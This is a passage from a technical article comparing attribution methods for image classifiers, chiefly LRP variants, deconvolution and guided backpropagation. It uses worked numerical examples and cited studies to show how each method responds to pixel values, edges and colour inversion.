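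At the output this is true by definition, because the relevance there is $F$ and the derivative of $F$ with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose that it holds for all units $j$ in some layer. Substituting $R_j = a_j\,\partial F/\partial a_j$ into the LRP-epsilon formula and adding up the portions gives, for a unit $i$ one layer further down,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{a_j}{z_j}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}.$$

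For a ReLU, the ratio $a_j / z_j$ is 1 when the input is positive, since the output then equals the input, and 0 when the input is negative, so it equals the ReLU's slope. The last sum is therefore the chain rule for $\partial F / \partial a_i$, and the claim holds for unit $i$ too. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives $R_i = x_i\,\partial F/\partial x_i$.

The same argument covers max pooling. According to *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, the guide to the LRP software library Zennit, the ordinary backward pass already handles pooling as LRP requires, by sending everything to the largest input. That input equals the pooled output, so the product of value and derivative doesn't change.

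With other activation functions, the ratio $a_j/z_j$ can differ from the slope. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP-epsilon is then the input multiplied by a modified gradient, in which this ratio replaces the slope at every unit. Programmers can compute it by overriding one line of the usual gradient code. The scores can be poor, because a sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, and only $\varepsilon$ keeps the ratio from growing without limit near 0. In the tests of Ancona and colleagues, the scores then concentrated on a few features. The cat and dog networks of Clark and colleagues don't have this problem because they use ReLUs.

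LRP-epsilon thus has the properties of gradient times input, including a score of 0 for any pixel encoded as 0. In a ReLU network without biases, it agrees with Integrated Gradients from an all-zero baseline. With biases, the two can differ. In the one-ReLU network from the previous section, LRP-epsilon assigns the whole output at $x = 2$ to the bias of the output unit and nothing to $x$, a failure that Integrated Gradients avoids.

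### Larger epsilon and biases

A larger $\varepsilon$ weakens the equivalence but leaves the pixel value in the formula. Repeating the proof with $\varepsilon$ included, each derivative that passes through an active unit picks up the factor

$$\frac{z_j}{z_j + \varepsilon}.$$

The factor is close to 1 for strongly active units and close to 0 for weakly active ones. The last step still multiplies the result by $x_i$. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the edge unit's scores halve to $(0.45, -0.15)$, and the stabiliser absorbs the other half of the relevance. If both pixels darken by 0.2, to $(0.7, 0.1)$, the scores become $(0.35, -0.05)$, although the contrast is the same.

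The value of $\varepsilon$ does matter for faint edges. At the input $(0.9, 0.85)$, the unit outputs only 0.05. A negligible $\varepsilon$ gives the scores $(0.9, -0.85)$, whereas $\varepsilon = 0.6$ reduces them to about $(0.07, -0.07)$. A large $\varepsilon$ in the first layer would therefore remove much of what LRP-epsilon shows for faint edges in bright areas. Zennit's guide uses values around $10^{-6}$ in several examples, which are far too small to have this effect. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of classifiers for tissue images, sets $\varepsilon = 1$, but only in the fully connected layer at the top.

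In the proof, each bias receives a share of the relevance, and that share never reaches the pixels. Bach and colleagues note that this share can instead go to the inputs. Zennit also has an option to compute the shares as if the bias were zero.

The choice affects one of the standard objections to LRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) cites the pair of networks from Sundararajan and colleagues as evidence that LRP in general violates Implementation Invariance. The two networks, described in the previous section, place a bias of −1 in different layers. At the input $(3, 1)$, LRP-epsilon gives the following scores:

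| | Bias in the output layer | Bias in the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bias receives its share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Shares computed without the bias | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

If the bias receives its share, the scores agree because both equal gradient times input. So for LRP-epsilon in a ReLU network, the violation comes from the treatment of biases and isn't inherent in the rule. LRP-alpha-beta can violate the axiom even in networks without biases.

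### How separate sums change the scores

With LRP-alpha-beta, the pixel values in the edge unit cancel:

$$R_1 = \alpha\,\frac{x_1}{x_1}\,(x_1 - x_2) = \alpha\,(x_1 - x_2), \qquad R_2 = -\beta\,\frac{-x_2}{-x_2}\,(x_1 - x_2) = -\beta\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

Each pixel is the only one with its sign, so it receives that sign's entire share. The scores then depend only on the difference between the pixels, as long as neither is 0. The table compares the rules for a negligible $\varepsilon$ and for $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$.

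| Pixels | Output | LRP-epsilon | LRP-alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.6 | (0.9, −0.3) | (1.2, −0.6) |
| Both darker: (0.7, 0.1) | 0.6 | (0.7, −0.1) | (1.2, −0.6) |
| Faint edge: (0.9, 0.85) | 0.05 | (0.9, −0.85) | (0.1, −0.05) |
| First row after colour inversion: (0.1, 0.7) | 0.6 | (−0.1, 0.7) | (−0.6, 1.2) |

Darkening both pixels changes the LRP-epsilon scores but not the LRP-alpha-beta scores. A faint edge between two bright pixels scores about as high as a strong edge under LRP-epsilon, at least for the brighter pixel, but only a twelfth as high under LRP-alpha-beta. An edge-sensitive method should behave roughly like LRP-alpha-beta.

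Colour inversion still affects LRP-alpha-beta, because the larger score goes to whichever pixel raised the sum, and inversion changes which pixel that is. In absolute value, the first pixel's score goes from twice the second's to half of it. Under LRP-epsilon, it goes from three times to a seventh. LRP-alpha-beta thus keeps both sides of an edge visible in either encoding, but with unequal scores. Edge-sensitivity as defined here requires high scores on both sides, so the rule meets the definition only approximately.

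Raw pixel values also affect the scores when several pixels' contributions have the same sign. For example, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3)$ again outputs 0.6 at the input $(0.8, 0.4, 0.3)$. The first two pixels share 1.2 in proportion to their values, so the scores are $(0.8, 0.4, -0.6)$. If all three pixels brighten by 0.1, the total for each sign stays the same, but the scores become about $(0.77, 0.43, -0.6)$.

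A unit with only positive weights responds to brightness. LRP-alpha-beta divides the unit's relevance among the pixels in proportion to their weighted values, so the map would look much like a patch of the image. A pixel encoded as 0 scores 0 under this rule too, because it contributes nothing to either sum.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, follow Ancona and colleagues in listing LRP-epsilon, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients as products of the input and a modified gradient, but they do not list LRP-alpha-beta. This distinction is useful but partly a matter of how the formulas are written, since $x_i$ is also a factor in the LRP-alpha-beta formula. In practice, the rules differ in their denominators. The LRP-epsilon denominator cancels against the unit's own output, so the pixel value remains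 as a factor. The LRP-alpha-beta denominator is a sum of weighted pixel values, which grows as the image brightens and offsets the $x_i$ in the numerator.

### Bounds on the scores

Separate sums also limit how large the scores can become. Under LRP-alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the absolute values of the positive portions from one unit add up to at most twice the absolute value of its relevance, and those of the negative portions to at most once that value. The sum of absolute scores can therefore at most triple from one layer to the next, whatever the weights are.

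Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derive a bound of this kind for networks of any depth. They write the rule as LRP-beta, with $1 + \beta$ in place of $\alpha$, and start with a relevance of 1 at the output. In a network with $n$ layers, the gap between the highest and the lowest possible pixel score is then at most

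$$2^{n-1}(1 + 2\beta)(1 + \beta)^{n-1} \quad \text{for } \beta > 0,$$

and at most 1 for $\beta = 0$. The weights don't appear in it. The corresponding bound for the gradient in a ReLU network is $2\,\|W_n\| \cdots \|W_1\|$, where $\|W_l\|$ measures the size of the weights in layer $l$, so it grows whenever the weights do.

The bound for LRP-beta is loose. For five layers and $\beta = 1$, it allows a gap of 768, while the tripling argument gives 243. Real maps presumably stay far below both. More importantly, large weights can't inflate the scores. Binder and colleagues also use this to explain why LRP maps change little when researchers randomise a network's later layers.

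Binder and colleagues state that LRP-epsilon lacks this independence from the weights, but they derive bounds only for LRP-beta, the gradient and a third rule, LRP-gamma. In ReLU networks, LRP-epsilon's dependence on the weights follows from the equivalence with gradient times input, because the gradient depends on the weights. Part of this dependence is only scale. Doubling the weights of one layer in a network without biases doubles both the output and the scores, so dividing the scores by the output removes the effect.

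Dividing by the output doesn't remove the effect of near-cancellation, however. For the faint edge at $(0.9, 0.85)$, the LRP-epsilon scores are 18 and −17 times the output, and they would be larger in magnitude for a fainter edge. The LRP-alpha-beta scores are 2 and −1 times the output at any contrast.

Binder and colleagues tested a practical consequence on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. They randomly altered each photograph many times, computed a map for each version, and averaged the maps in two separate batches. They measured how much the two averages differed. One set of alterations changed brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and another added random noise. The ResNet-50 results are the most relevant here because this convolutional network uses ReLUs, so gradient times input stands in for LRP-epsilon.

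| ResNet-50: difference between averages, gradient times input relative to LRP-beta | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, maps as computed | 337 to 338 | 52 |
| Colour and lighting, maps as computed | 819 to 836 | 127 to 129 |
| Noise, averages scaled to equal length | 5.4 to 8.0 | 2.4 to 3.4 |
| Colour and lighting, averages scaled to equal length, 25 and 50 maps | 2.7 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

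The very large ratios in the upper half arise mostly because the maps for gradient times input contain larger numbers. After scaling, $\beta = 1$ has hardly any advantage when only colour and lighting change. For a second convolutional network, EfficientNet-V2-S, the ratio drops to 0.9.

I read this as mild evidence against a sharp division between the two LRP rules, at least for moderate changes in lighting. It is mild because multiplying all pixel values by the same factor hardly changes the relative scores under either rule, which makes it a much weaker test than colour inversion.

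### Different rules for different layers

Practitioners rarely apply one rule throughout a network. The histopathology study used LRP-epsilon for the fully connected layer and LRP-alpha-beta for the convolutional layers. Zennit offers this division ready-made, along with several variants:

| Name in Zennit | Fully connected layers | Convolutional layers | First layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | LRP-epsilon | Positive contributions only | As other layers of its type |
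| EpsilonPlusFlat | LRP-epsilon | Positive contributions only | Flat rule |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | LRP-epsilon | $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | As other layers of its type |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | LRP-epsilon | $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | Flat rule |
| EpsilonGammaBox | LRP-epsilon | LRP-gamma with $\gamma = 0.25$ | Bounded-input rule |

Counting only positive contributions corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$. LRP-gamma lies between LRP-epsilon and that setting, because it adds $\gamma$ times each positive contribution to the ordinary one:

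$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} \big(z_{i'j} + \gamma z_{i'j}^+\big)}\, R_j.$$

At $\gamma = 0$, the edge unit's scores are $(0.9, -0.3)$, the same as under LRP-epsilon. At $\gamma = 1$ they are $(0.72, -0.12)$, and as $\gamma$ grows they approach $(0.6, 0)$. A user can therefore move gradually from one kind of behaviour to another by changing $\gamma$, which is a reason to think of LRP-epsilon and LRP-alpha-beta as related methods.

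The *first-layer rule* passes relevance from the first layer of units to the pixels, which is the last step. It has a particularly direct effect on value-sensitivity because this is the only step in which raw pixel values appear as $a_i$ in the formula. The *flat rule* removes them by dividing a unit's relevance equally among all the inputs its filter covers, as if all inputs and weights were the same. For the edge unit, it gives $(0.3, 0.3)$ in either encoding.

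The *bounded-input rule*, which Zennit calls ZBox, uses the lowest and highest possible pixel values. If these are 0 and 1, an input's share is proportional to $w_{ij} x_i$ for a positive weight and to $|w_{ij}|(1 - x_i)$ for a negative one. A dark pixel therefore gets credit where the unit responds to darkness. Colour inversion swaps $x_i$ with $1 - x_i$ and flips the sign of the weight, so the shares don't change. At the input $(0.6, 0)$, this rule gives the black pixel 0.375 and the bright pixel 0.225, whereas LRP-epsilon and LRP-alpha-beta both give the black pixel nothing.

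The thin line from the previous section, a single pixel at 0.9 on a background of 0.3, shows how much the last step matters. Suppose LRP-epsilon handles the layer that sums the differences between neighbours, which gives each of the two active edge units a relevance of 0.6. Suppose also that only the first-layer rule varies.

| First-layer rule | Line | Each pixel beside it | Line after inversion | Each pixel beside it after inversion |
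|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-epsilon | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 2.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| Flat | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Bounded-input | 0.675 | 0.2625 | 0.675 | 0.2625 |

Under every rule, the scores in each encoding add up to the output of 1.2, and the uniform background further away scores 0. Inversion cuts the line's absolute score to a ninth under LRP-epsilon and to half under LRP-alpha-beta, but leaves it unchanged under the flat and bounded-input rules. Two studies that both report using "LRP" could therefore get quite different measurements on a thin, light logo.

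The flat rule blurs the map by about the width of a filter. A 3 by 3 filter over three colour channels has 27 inputs, and the rule gives each the same share, including those that had no effect on the unit. The rule also doesn't guarantee an edge-sensitive map. Pixel values don't affect how relevance is shared within a filter's patch, but units that respond to overall brightness can still have more relevance in bright areas.

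### Batch normalisation and equivalent networks

Many networks include *batch normalisation*, a step that rescales a filter's output using statistics collected during training. After training, this step just multiplies the output by one constant and adds another. Software can therefore merge it into the neighbouring layer by adjusting that layer's weights and biases, without changing the network's output. Zennit's guide recommends merging before applying LRP, because LRP can give different scores for the merged and unmerged versions.

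For example, let a normalisation step follow the difference $x_1 - x_2$ and compute

$$y = 2\,(x_1 - x_2) - 0.6.$$

For the pixels $(0.9, 0.3)$, the result is again 0.6. If software passes relevance through the normalisation step unchanged, LRP-alpha-beta gives $(1.2, -0.6)$ as before. After merging, the unit has weights of 2 and −2 and a bias of −0.6. The bias accounts for half of the negative sum, so the scores are $(1.2, -0.3)$. The darker pixels $(0.7, 0.1)$ get $(1.2, -0.15)$. The second pixel's score therefore varies with brightness at constant contrast, which didn't happen without a bias. Setting the bias to zero in the relevance computation restores $(1.2, -0.6)$ in both cases. Binder and colleagues did this for LRP-beta.

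Under LRP-epsilon with a share for the bias, the merged unit gives $(1.8, -0.6)$, twice the scores from passing relevance straight through. Normalisation uses a separate factor for each filter, so passing relevance straight through it changes how much each filter contributes to the final map. If the factor were 2 for every filter, the pattern would not change.

LRP-alpha-beta depends on a network's wiring even without biases. According to the guide, two consecutive linear layers can give different scores from a single layer that does the same calculation. In the two-pixel example, $x_1 - x_2$ can also be computed as the sum of two hidden units, $h_1 = 2x_1 - 5x_2$ and $h_2 = -x_1 + 4x_2$. At $(0.9, 0.3)$, both equal 0.3, and their sum is 0.6. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the single unit gives $(0.6, 0)$, whereas the two-layer version gives $(0.3, 0.3)$, because only the second pixel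 raises $h_2$. LRP-epsilon gives $(0.9, -0.3)$ for both versions. A user who sees the second pixel marked in one LRP-alpha-beta map and not in the other therefore can't conclude that the two networks respond to it differently. One could still argue that an explanation should reflect the wiring, since the hidden units are part of how the network reaches its result.

### How far the settings change results on real networks

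The small examples show that settings can matter, but not by how much in practice. The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* measures their effect with a common test of faithfulness, which removes pixels in order of score, highest first, and records how quickly the network's output falls. For ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and the image transformer SwinV2-Tiny, results averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs got worse when $\beta$ was too high or $\gamma$ too low. In an example for the transformer, the supplement shows $\gamma = 10$ as too low and $\gamma = 1000$ as suitable. Zennit's ready-made combination uses $\gamma = 0.25$, but only for convolutional layers and together with other rules, so the two recommendations don't directly conflict.

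This test measures whether the highest scores belong to pixels that the network depends on. A setting could do well on it while favouring either raw pixel values or edges.

According to *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023), researchers often neglect the search for good parameters, and explanations can suffer as a result. The paper also describes earlier evidence that merging batch normalisation arguably improved explanations for simple architectures, and notes that the many measures of explanation quality partly contradict one another. There may therefore be no single best version of LRP to test. An experiment on "LRP-alpha-beta" tests particular values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with a particular first-layer rule and treatment of biases, and another combination could respond differently to the same change in pixel values.

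## Deconvolution: a backward pass without multiplication by pixel values

Unlike the other four methods in their usual form, deconvolution never multiplies by a pixel value. It sends a signal from one unit of the network down to the pixels, and the photograph affects the result only through the positions of the largest values in the max pooling blocks.

### Unpool, rectify, filter

Zeiler and Fergus designed the method to show what excites a single filter inside a network. For a sample of filters, they looked up the nine strongest responses in a collection of photographs and mapped each response back to the pixels. The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass, during which the software records which position in each pooling block held the largest value. Zeiler and Fergus call these records *switches*. The software then sets all other activations in the chosen layer to zero and repeats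 three steps until it reaches the pixels:

1. Unpooling puts each value back at the position that the switch recorded and fills the rest of the block with zeros.
2. Rectifying applies a ReLU to the backward signal, so that negative values become zero.
3. Filtering convolves the result with the network's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. This spreads each value over the area that its filter covered on the way up, in proportion to the filter's weights.

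Zeiler and Fergus justify the second step by analogy with the forward pass. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so their reconstruction shouldn't be negative either. The last step before the pixels is filtering, so the pixel scores can have either sign.

They also describe the result as resembling a small piece of the photograph, with structures weighted by their contribution to the unit's activation. The result does resemble a piece of the photograph, but the weighting doesn't follow from the algorithm because of how it handles the ReLUs.

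### The ReLU step in three methods

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compared deconvolution with the plain gradient one layer type at a time. The two procedures treat convolutions and max pooling alike and differ only at the ReLUs. Let $z$ be a ReLU's input in the forward pass and $s$ the signal that reaches it from above in the backward pass. The gradient passes $s$ on if $z$ is positive, while deconvolution passes it on if $s$ itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions into *guided backpropagation*, which passes $s$ on only if both $z$ and $s$ are positive.

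| Value entering the ReLU ($z$) | Signal from above ($s$) | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues block negative signals on purpose, because these belong to units that reduce the activation they want to visualise. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation therefore both hide evidence against a class. Deconvolution also lets signals through units that were off in the forward pass (the third row), even though these units contributed nothing to the output for this photograph.

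### The same map for an edge and a flat pair

For the edge unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and a starting signal of 1, the deconvolution map is the pair of weights, $(1, -1)$. The map is the same for the pixels $(0.9, 0.3)$, the darker pair $(0.7, 0.1)$, and the flat pair $(0.9, 0.9)$, where there is no edge and the unit outputs 0. For the flat pair, the gradient and guided backpropagation both give $(0, 0)$ if we take the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0.

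The scores in this example depend on the starting signal. Zeiler and Fergus start from the unit's own activation, which would give $(0.6, -0.6)$ for the first pair and $(0, 0)$ for the flat one. Later researchers usually treat deconvolution as a modified gradient and start from 1. In a larger network with a positive output, the choice only rescales the whole map, so it doesn't affect a pixel's score relative to the image average. In either version, a lower-layer edge unit with zero output still passes on any positive signal it receives from above.

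Without pooling layers, then, the map for a given output would be the same for every photograph, apart from its overall scale. Springenberg and colleagues used a network that has no pooling layers and instead shrinks its grids by moving the filters two positions at a time. This let them run deconvolution without an image to see what the filters had learned. They got clear patterns for the first three layers but no recognisable structure higher up. Their explanation is that each higher unit responds to patterns too varied for a single picture to represent.

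### How pooling positions trace edges

A small example network takes a row of five pixels as input and has four edge units. Each unit subtracts a pixel from its right-hand neighbour and applies a ReLU. A pooling layer then outputs the largest of the four results.

| Pixels | Edge units | Recorded position | Deconvolution map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0.6, 0 | Third | 0, 0, −1, 1, 0 |
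| Edge moved: 0.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | First | −1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Faint edge: 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0.05, 0 | Third | 0, 0, −1, 1, 0 |
| Flat: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Tie, first by convention | −1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| First row after colour inversion | 0, 0, 0.6, 0 | Third | 0, 0, 1, −1, 0 |

The map now follows the edge when it moves, and both sides of the edge get equally large scores. But the size of the scores doesn't depend on the strength of the edge, so the faint edge gets scores as large as the strong one, unlike under LRP-alpha-beta. The flat row also gets a mark, at an arbitrary position.

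Further pooling removes many of these false marks. Suppose the next layer pools over two such rows, one with an edge of 0.6 and one flat. The switch points to the row with the edge, so the flat row gets no signal. More generally, the signal goes to a sharp structure rather than its weaker surroundings, provided that both fall within the same pooling block.

In the cat and dog networks, this competition is rather local. Three rounds of 2 by 2 pooling combine areas of about 8 by 8 pixels, plus a margin for the filter width. Above the last pooling layer, the backward pass does not depend on the photograph, so the signal from the fully connected layers is the same for every image. A logo can therefore take signal from nearby pixels but not from the opposite corner. Its absolute scores can also rise because signals from several filters reinforce each other at the same position, whereas they would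 partly cancel in a less orderly texture.

The last row of the table uses the exact counterpart network for inverted colours, which has negated first-layer weights and shifted biases. Its units have the same values as in the original network, so the switches and the backward signal down to the first layer are also the same. Only the last filtering step differs, and it reverses the sign of every score. The absolute map is therefore identical in both encodings for any network and its exact counterpart.

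The plain gradient and guided backpropagation also have this property, so it comes from the missing multiplication by the input and not from deconvolution's ReLU step. It isn't specific to edges either. For example, a unit that detects brightness, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, has the counterpart $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - x'_1 - x'_2)$ for inverted colours, and the maps are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. If pooling selected the brightest spot in an area, deconvolution would mark that spot in both encodings. Stability under colour inversion is therefore good evidence that a method doesn't follow raw pixel values, but it isn't enough to establish that the method follows edges.

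### The image-recovery theory

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that deconvolution and guided backpropagation partly reconstruct the input image. They start with a network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU, a fully connected output layer and no biases. Its weights are independent normal random variables with mean zero.

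Let $y_j$ be the $j$-th patch of the image, $w_i$ the $i$-th filter, and $V_{ij}$ the weight that connects the filter's response at that patch to the chosen output. Up to scale, guided backpropagation paints the following pattern onto patch $j$ and then adds up the overlapping patches:

$$\sum_i \max(V_{ij}, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[\,w_i \cdot y_j > 0\,].$$

The last factor is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 otherwise. With many filters, the sum approaches an average over random filters, which Nie and colleagues calculate as

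$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\;\mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|},$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights and $\|y\|$ is the length of the patch as a vector. A random filter that responds to a patch resembles it slightly, and everything else about the filter averages out. The filters thus add up to a copy of the patch, and the patches to a copy of the image, although the network has learned nothing.

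Recovery requires both a backward ReLU and a mechanism that selects filters according to the image. The backward ReLU removes the negative output weights, which would otherwise cancel the positive ones. The selection is needed because the average over all random filters is zero.

| Method in a random network | Backward ReLU | How the image selects filters | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Forward ReLU | Noise |
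| Deconvolution without pooling | Yes | Not at all | Noise |
| Deconvolution with max pooling | Yes | Pooling positions | Imperfect copy of the image |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes | Forward ReLU | Copy of the image |

Max pooling can replace the forward ReLU because inactive units have the value 0, so the maximum in a block usually belongs to an active unit. The replacement is imperfect because pooling selects one unit per block even when none are active, and discards all but one when several are. Nie and colleagues suggest that these errors cause the texture-like patterns that deconvolution adds to its maps. In their experiment with a photograph of a tabby cat, deconvolution produced noise in the random network and a recognisable cat once they added a pooling layer.

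Small filters matter because the number of filters needed grows with the number of inputs per filter. For 3 by 3 filters over three colour channels, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Without such *local connections*, every unit takes the whole image as input, and the number needed becomes unrealistically large. A convolutional network with 64 filters copied a full-size photograph better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units copied a shrunken version.

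They extend the result to deeper random networks by showing that the backward signal keeps roughly the same statistical form on its way down.

### Why a recovered image need not be an edge map

This theory doesn't predict edges. The quantity that a random network recovers is the patch itself, so the brighter pixel of a patch gets the higher score. For a patch of two pixels at $(0.9, 0.3)$, the formula gives $(0.95, 0.32)$. If the colours are inverted and the random filters stay as they are, it gives $(0.14, 0.99)$. Guided backpropagation would thus be value-sensitive within each patch of such a network, although it never multiplies by a pixel value. (The earlier result about colour inversion still holds, since the exact counterpart of a random network has shifted biases and falls outside the theorem.)

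The step from patches to the whole image also requires all patches to have the same length, which Nie and colleagues describe as an idealisation. In a photograph of a bright sky above a dark roof, the patches have different lengths. Without that assumption, a flat patch at $(0.9, 0.9)$ and one at $(0.3, 0.3)$ both become $(0.71, 0.71)$, so differences in brightness between large even areas disappear.

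Deconvolution's sensitivity to edges comes from training. Nie and colleagues point out that trained first-layer filters typically detect edges, so patches without edges tend to drop out. If we extend their symmetry argument to filters that are random except that each one's weights sum to zero, the same average recovers the patch minus its mean brightness. The pair $(0.9, 0.3)$ then gives $(0.71, -0.71)$, its inverted version gives $(-0.71, 0.71)$, and a flat pair gives nothing. This nearly meets the definition of edge-sensitivity, except that the result doesn't depend on contrast. Real filters are neither random nor exactly balanced, so the argument suggests why trained networks should produce outlines but doesn't prove that they do.

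### What the pooling positions contribute

In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) compared eight versions of the backward pass, combining two ways of unpooling (to the recorded position or always to the centre of the block) with four treatments of the ReLU (the forward condition, the backward condition, both, or neither). On a photograph of a trilobite fossil, only versions with the backward condition recovered the edges. Unpooling to the recorded positions made the pictures slightly clearer. With both ReLU conditions, the fossil was still recognisable when unpooling always went to the centre, and Mahendran and Vedaldi found that picture arguably crisper than the one from standard deconvolution.

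Springenberg and colleagues report that deconvolution "fails completely" without switches, which seems to contradict this finding. They also found that guided backpropagation works equally well with and without switches, because the record of which ReLUs were on carries information about the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiment also used that record when it produced a recognisable picture without pooling positions. The results are therefore consistent, since the backward pass needs some source of information about the image and standard deconvolution has only the switches. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) also describes the positions of the maxima as crucial to deconvolution, though it cites Springenberg and colleagues for this.

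Springenberg and colleagues added max pooling to their network only after training, which may have put deconvolution at a disadvantage in their test. They checked this with a network that had max pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner pictures.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also measured how much information about a photograph the two records contain. They trained networks to reconstruct images from a classifier's output plus the pooling positions, the ReLU record, or both. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the pooling positions alone than with the ReLU record alone. Adding the ReLU record to the pooling positions reduced the error by another 15%. So the pooling positions contain more information than the ReLU record, even though they did less to sharpen the trilobite.

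Neither record stores how strongly a unit responded. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to the Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into waves. Keeping each wave's position (its *phase*) but replacing its strength with a random number preserves the image's outlines. Deconvolution similarly keeps the locations and signs of the strongest responses, which would explain why its maps show outlines largely regardless of contrast.

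### From image recovery to the model's decision

Nie and colleagues conclude that deconvolution and guided backpropagation are in principle unrelated to a network's decisions. They compared both methods with the plain gradient on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using VGG-16, a standard convolutional network. For each photograph and method, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other two methods. They also altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed substantially, while the deconvolution and guided backpropagation maps hardly changed.

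Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained similar results when they kept the pooling positions and ReLU records fixed and changed the unit where the backward pass starts. The picture barely changed whether they started from the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, or a random positive mixture of all units, particularly in deep layers. They saw this with the plain gradient as well, which seems to conflict with the distances that Nie and colleagues measured. The two findings may be compatible, because a numerical distance also reflects changes in sign and fine noise that people would overlook in a picture.

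Deconvolution also did poorly at locating objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi used each map as the starting point for a program that separates an object from its background, and compared the results with hand-drawn outlines for 4,276 photographs. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true objects, divided by the total area they cover. With AlexNet, deconvolution scored 48.3%, compared with 57.1% for the gradient and 55.6% for the combination of both ReLU conditions. A blurry blob that was the same for every photograph scored 46.3%.

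This is strong evidence that deconvolution reveals little about why a network preferred one class to another, but its maps still depend on the model. A trained network's filters determine which patches survive, and different filters would keep different patches. Nie and colleagues describe the recovery in trained networks as partial for this reason. A map can depend heavily on what the filters have learned and still look the same for "tabby" and "panda". The panda test has a related weakness, because a tiny alteration hardly changes which edges the lower layers detect, so even an accurate picture of those layers should stay nearly the same.

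The theoretical argument is also weaker for trained networks than for random ones. Nie and colleagues find that the weights of two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have similar distributions, and infer that the maps for any two units in that layer are nearly the same. But two units with the same distribution of weights can connect most strongly to entirely different parts of the image. The measured distances between classes support their conclusion better than the similar weight distributions do.

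The experiment by Clark and colleagues shows that deconvolution maps are not completely independent of the model. The logo's deconvolution scores in the same test images differed between networks trained on different versions of the cat and dog data. The training data accounted for 31% of the variation, the highest share among the five methods. But whether the logo had predicted the class in training accounted for only 2%, so the maps depended on the network while showing little about the shortcut.

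A more basic objection to deconvolution as an explanation needs no theory of image recovery, because it follows from the ReLU step. Consider a network with four pixels and no pooling:

$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4).$$

For the input $(0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3)$, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.6, so the network's output is −0.6. The gradient is $(0, 0, -1, 1)$, which correctly identifies the third and fourth pixels. Deconvolution gives $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, marking the flat pair, which had no effect on the output, and omitting the edge that produced it. Guided backpropagation gives zero everywhere. In a real network, pooling reduces the first error because inactive units are rarely selected over active ones, but it does not restore the evidence that the backward ReLU removes.

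## The watermark experiment with standard colours

The formulas suggest that all five methods should highlight a bright, sharp-edged object, but they don't show how strongly, or how much the highlighting depends on what a network has learned. Clark and colleagues measured both with a watermark. They chose it because of a well-known case in which researchers used LRP to discover that a classifier was recognising horses by a copyright tag.

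### The copyright tag in the horse photographs

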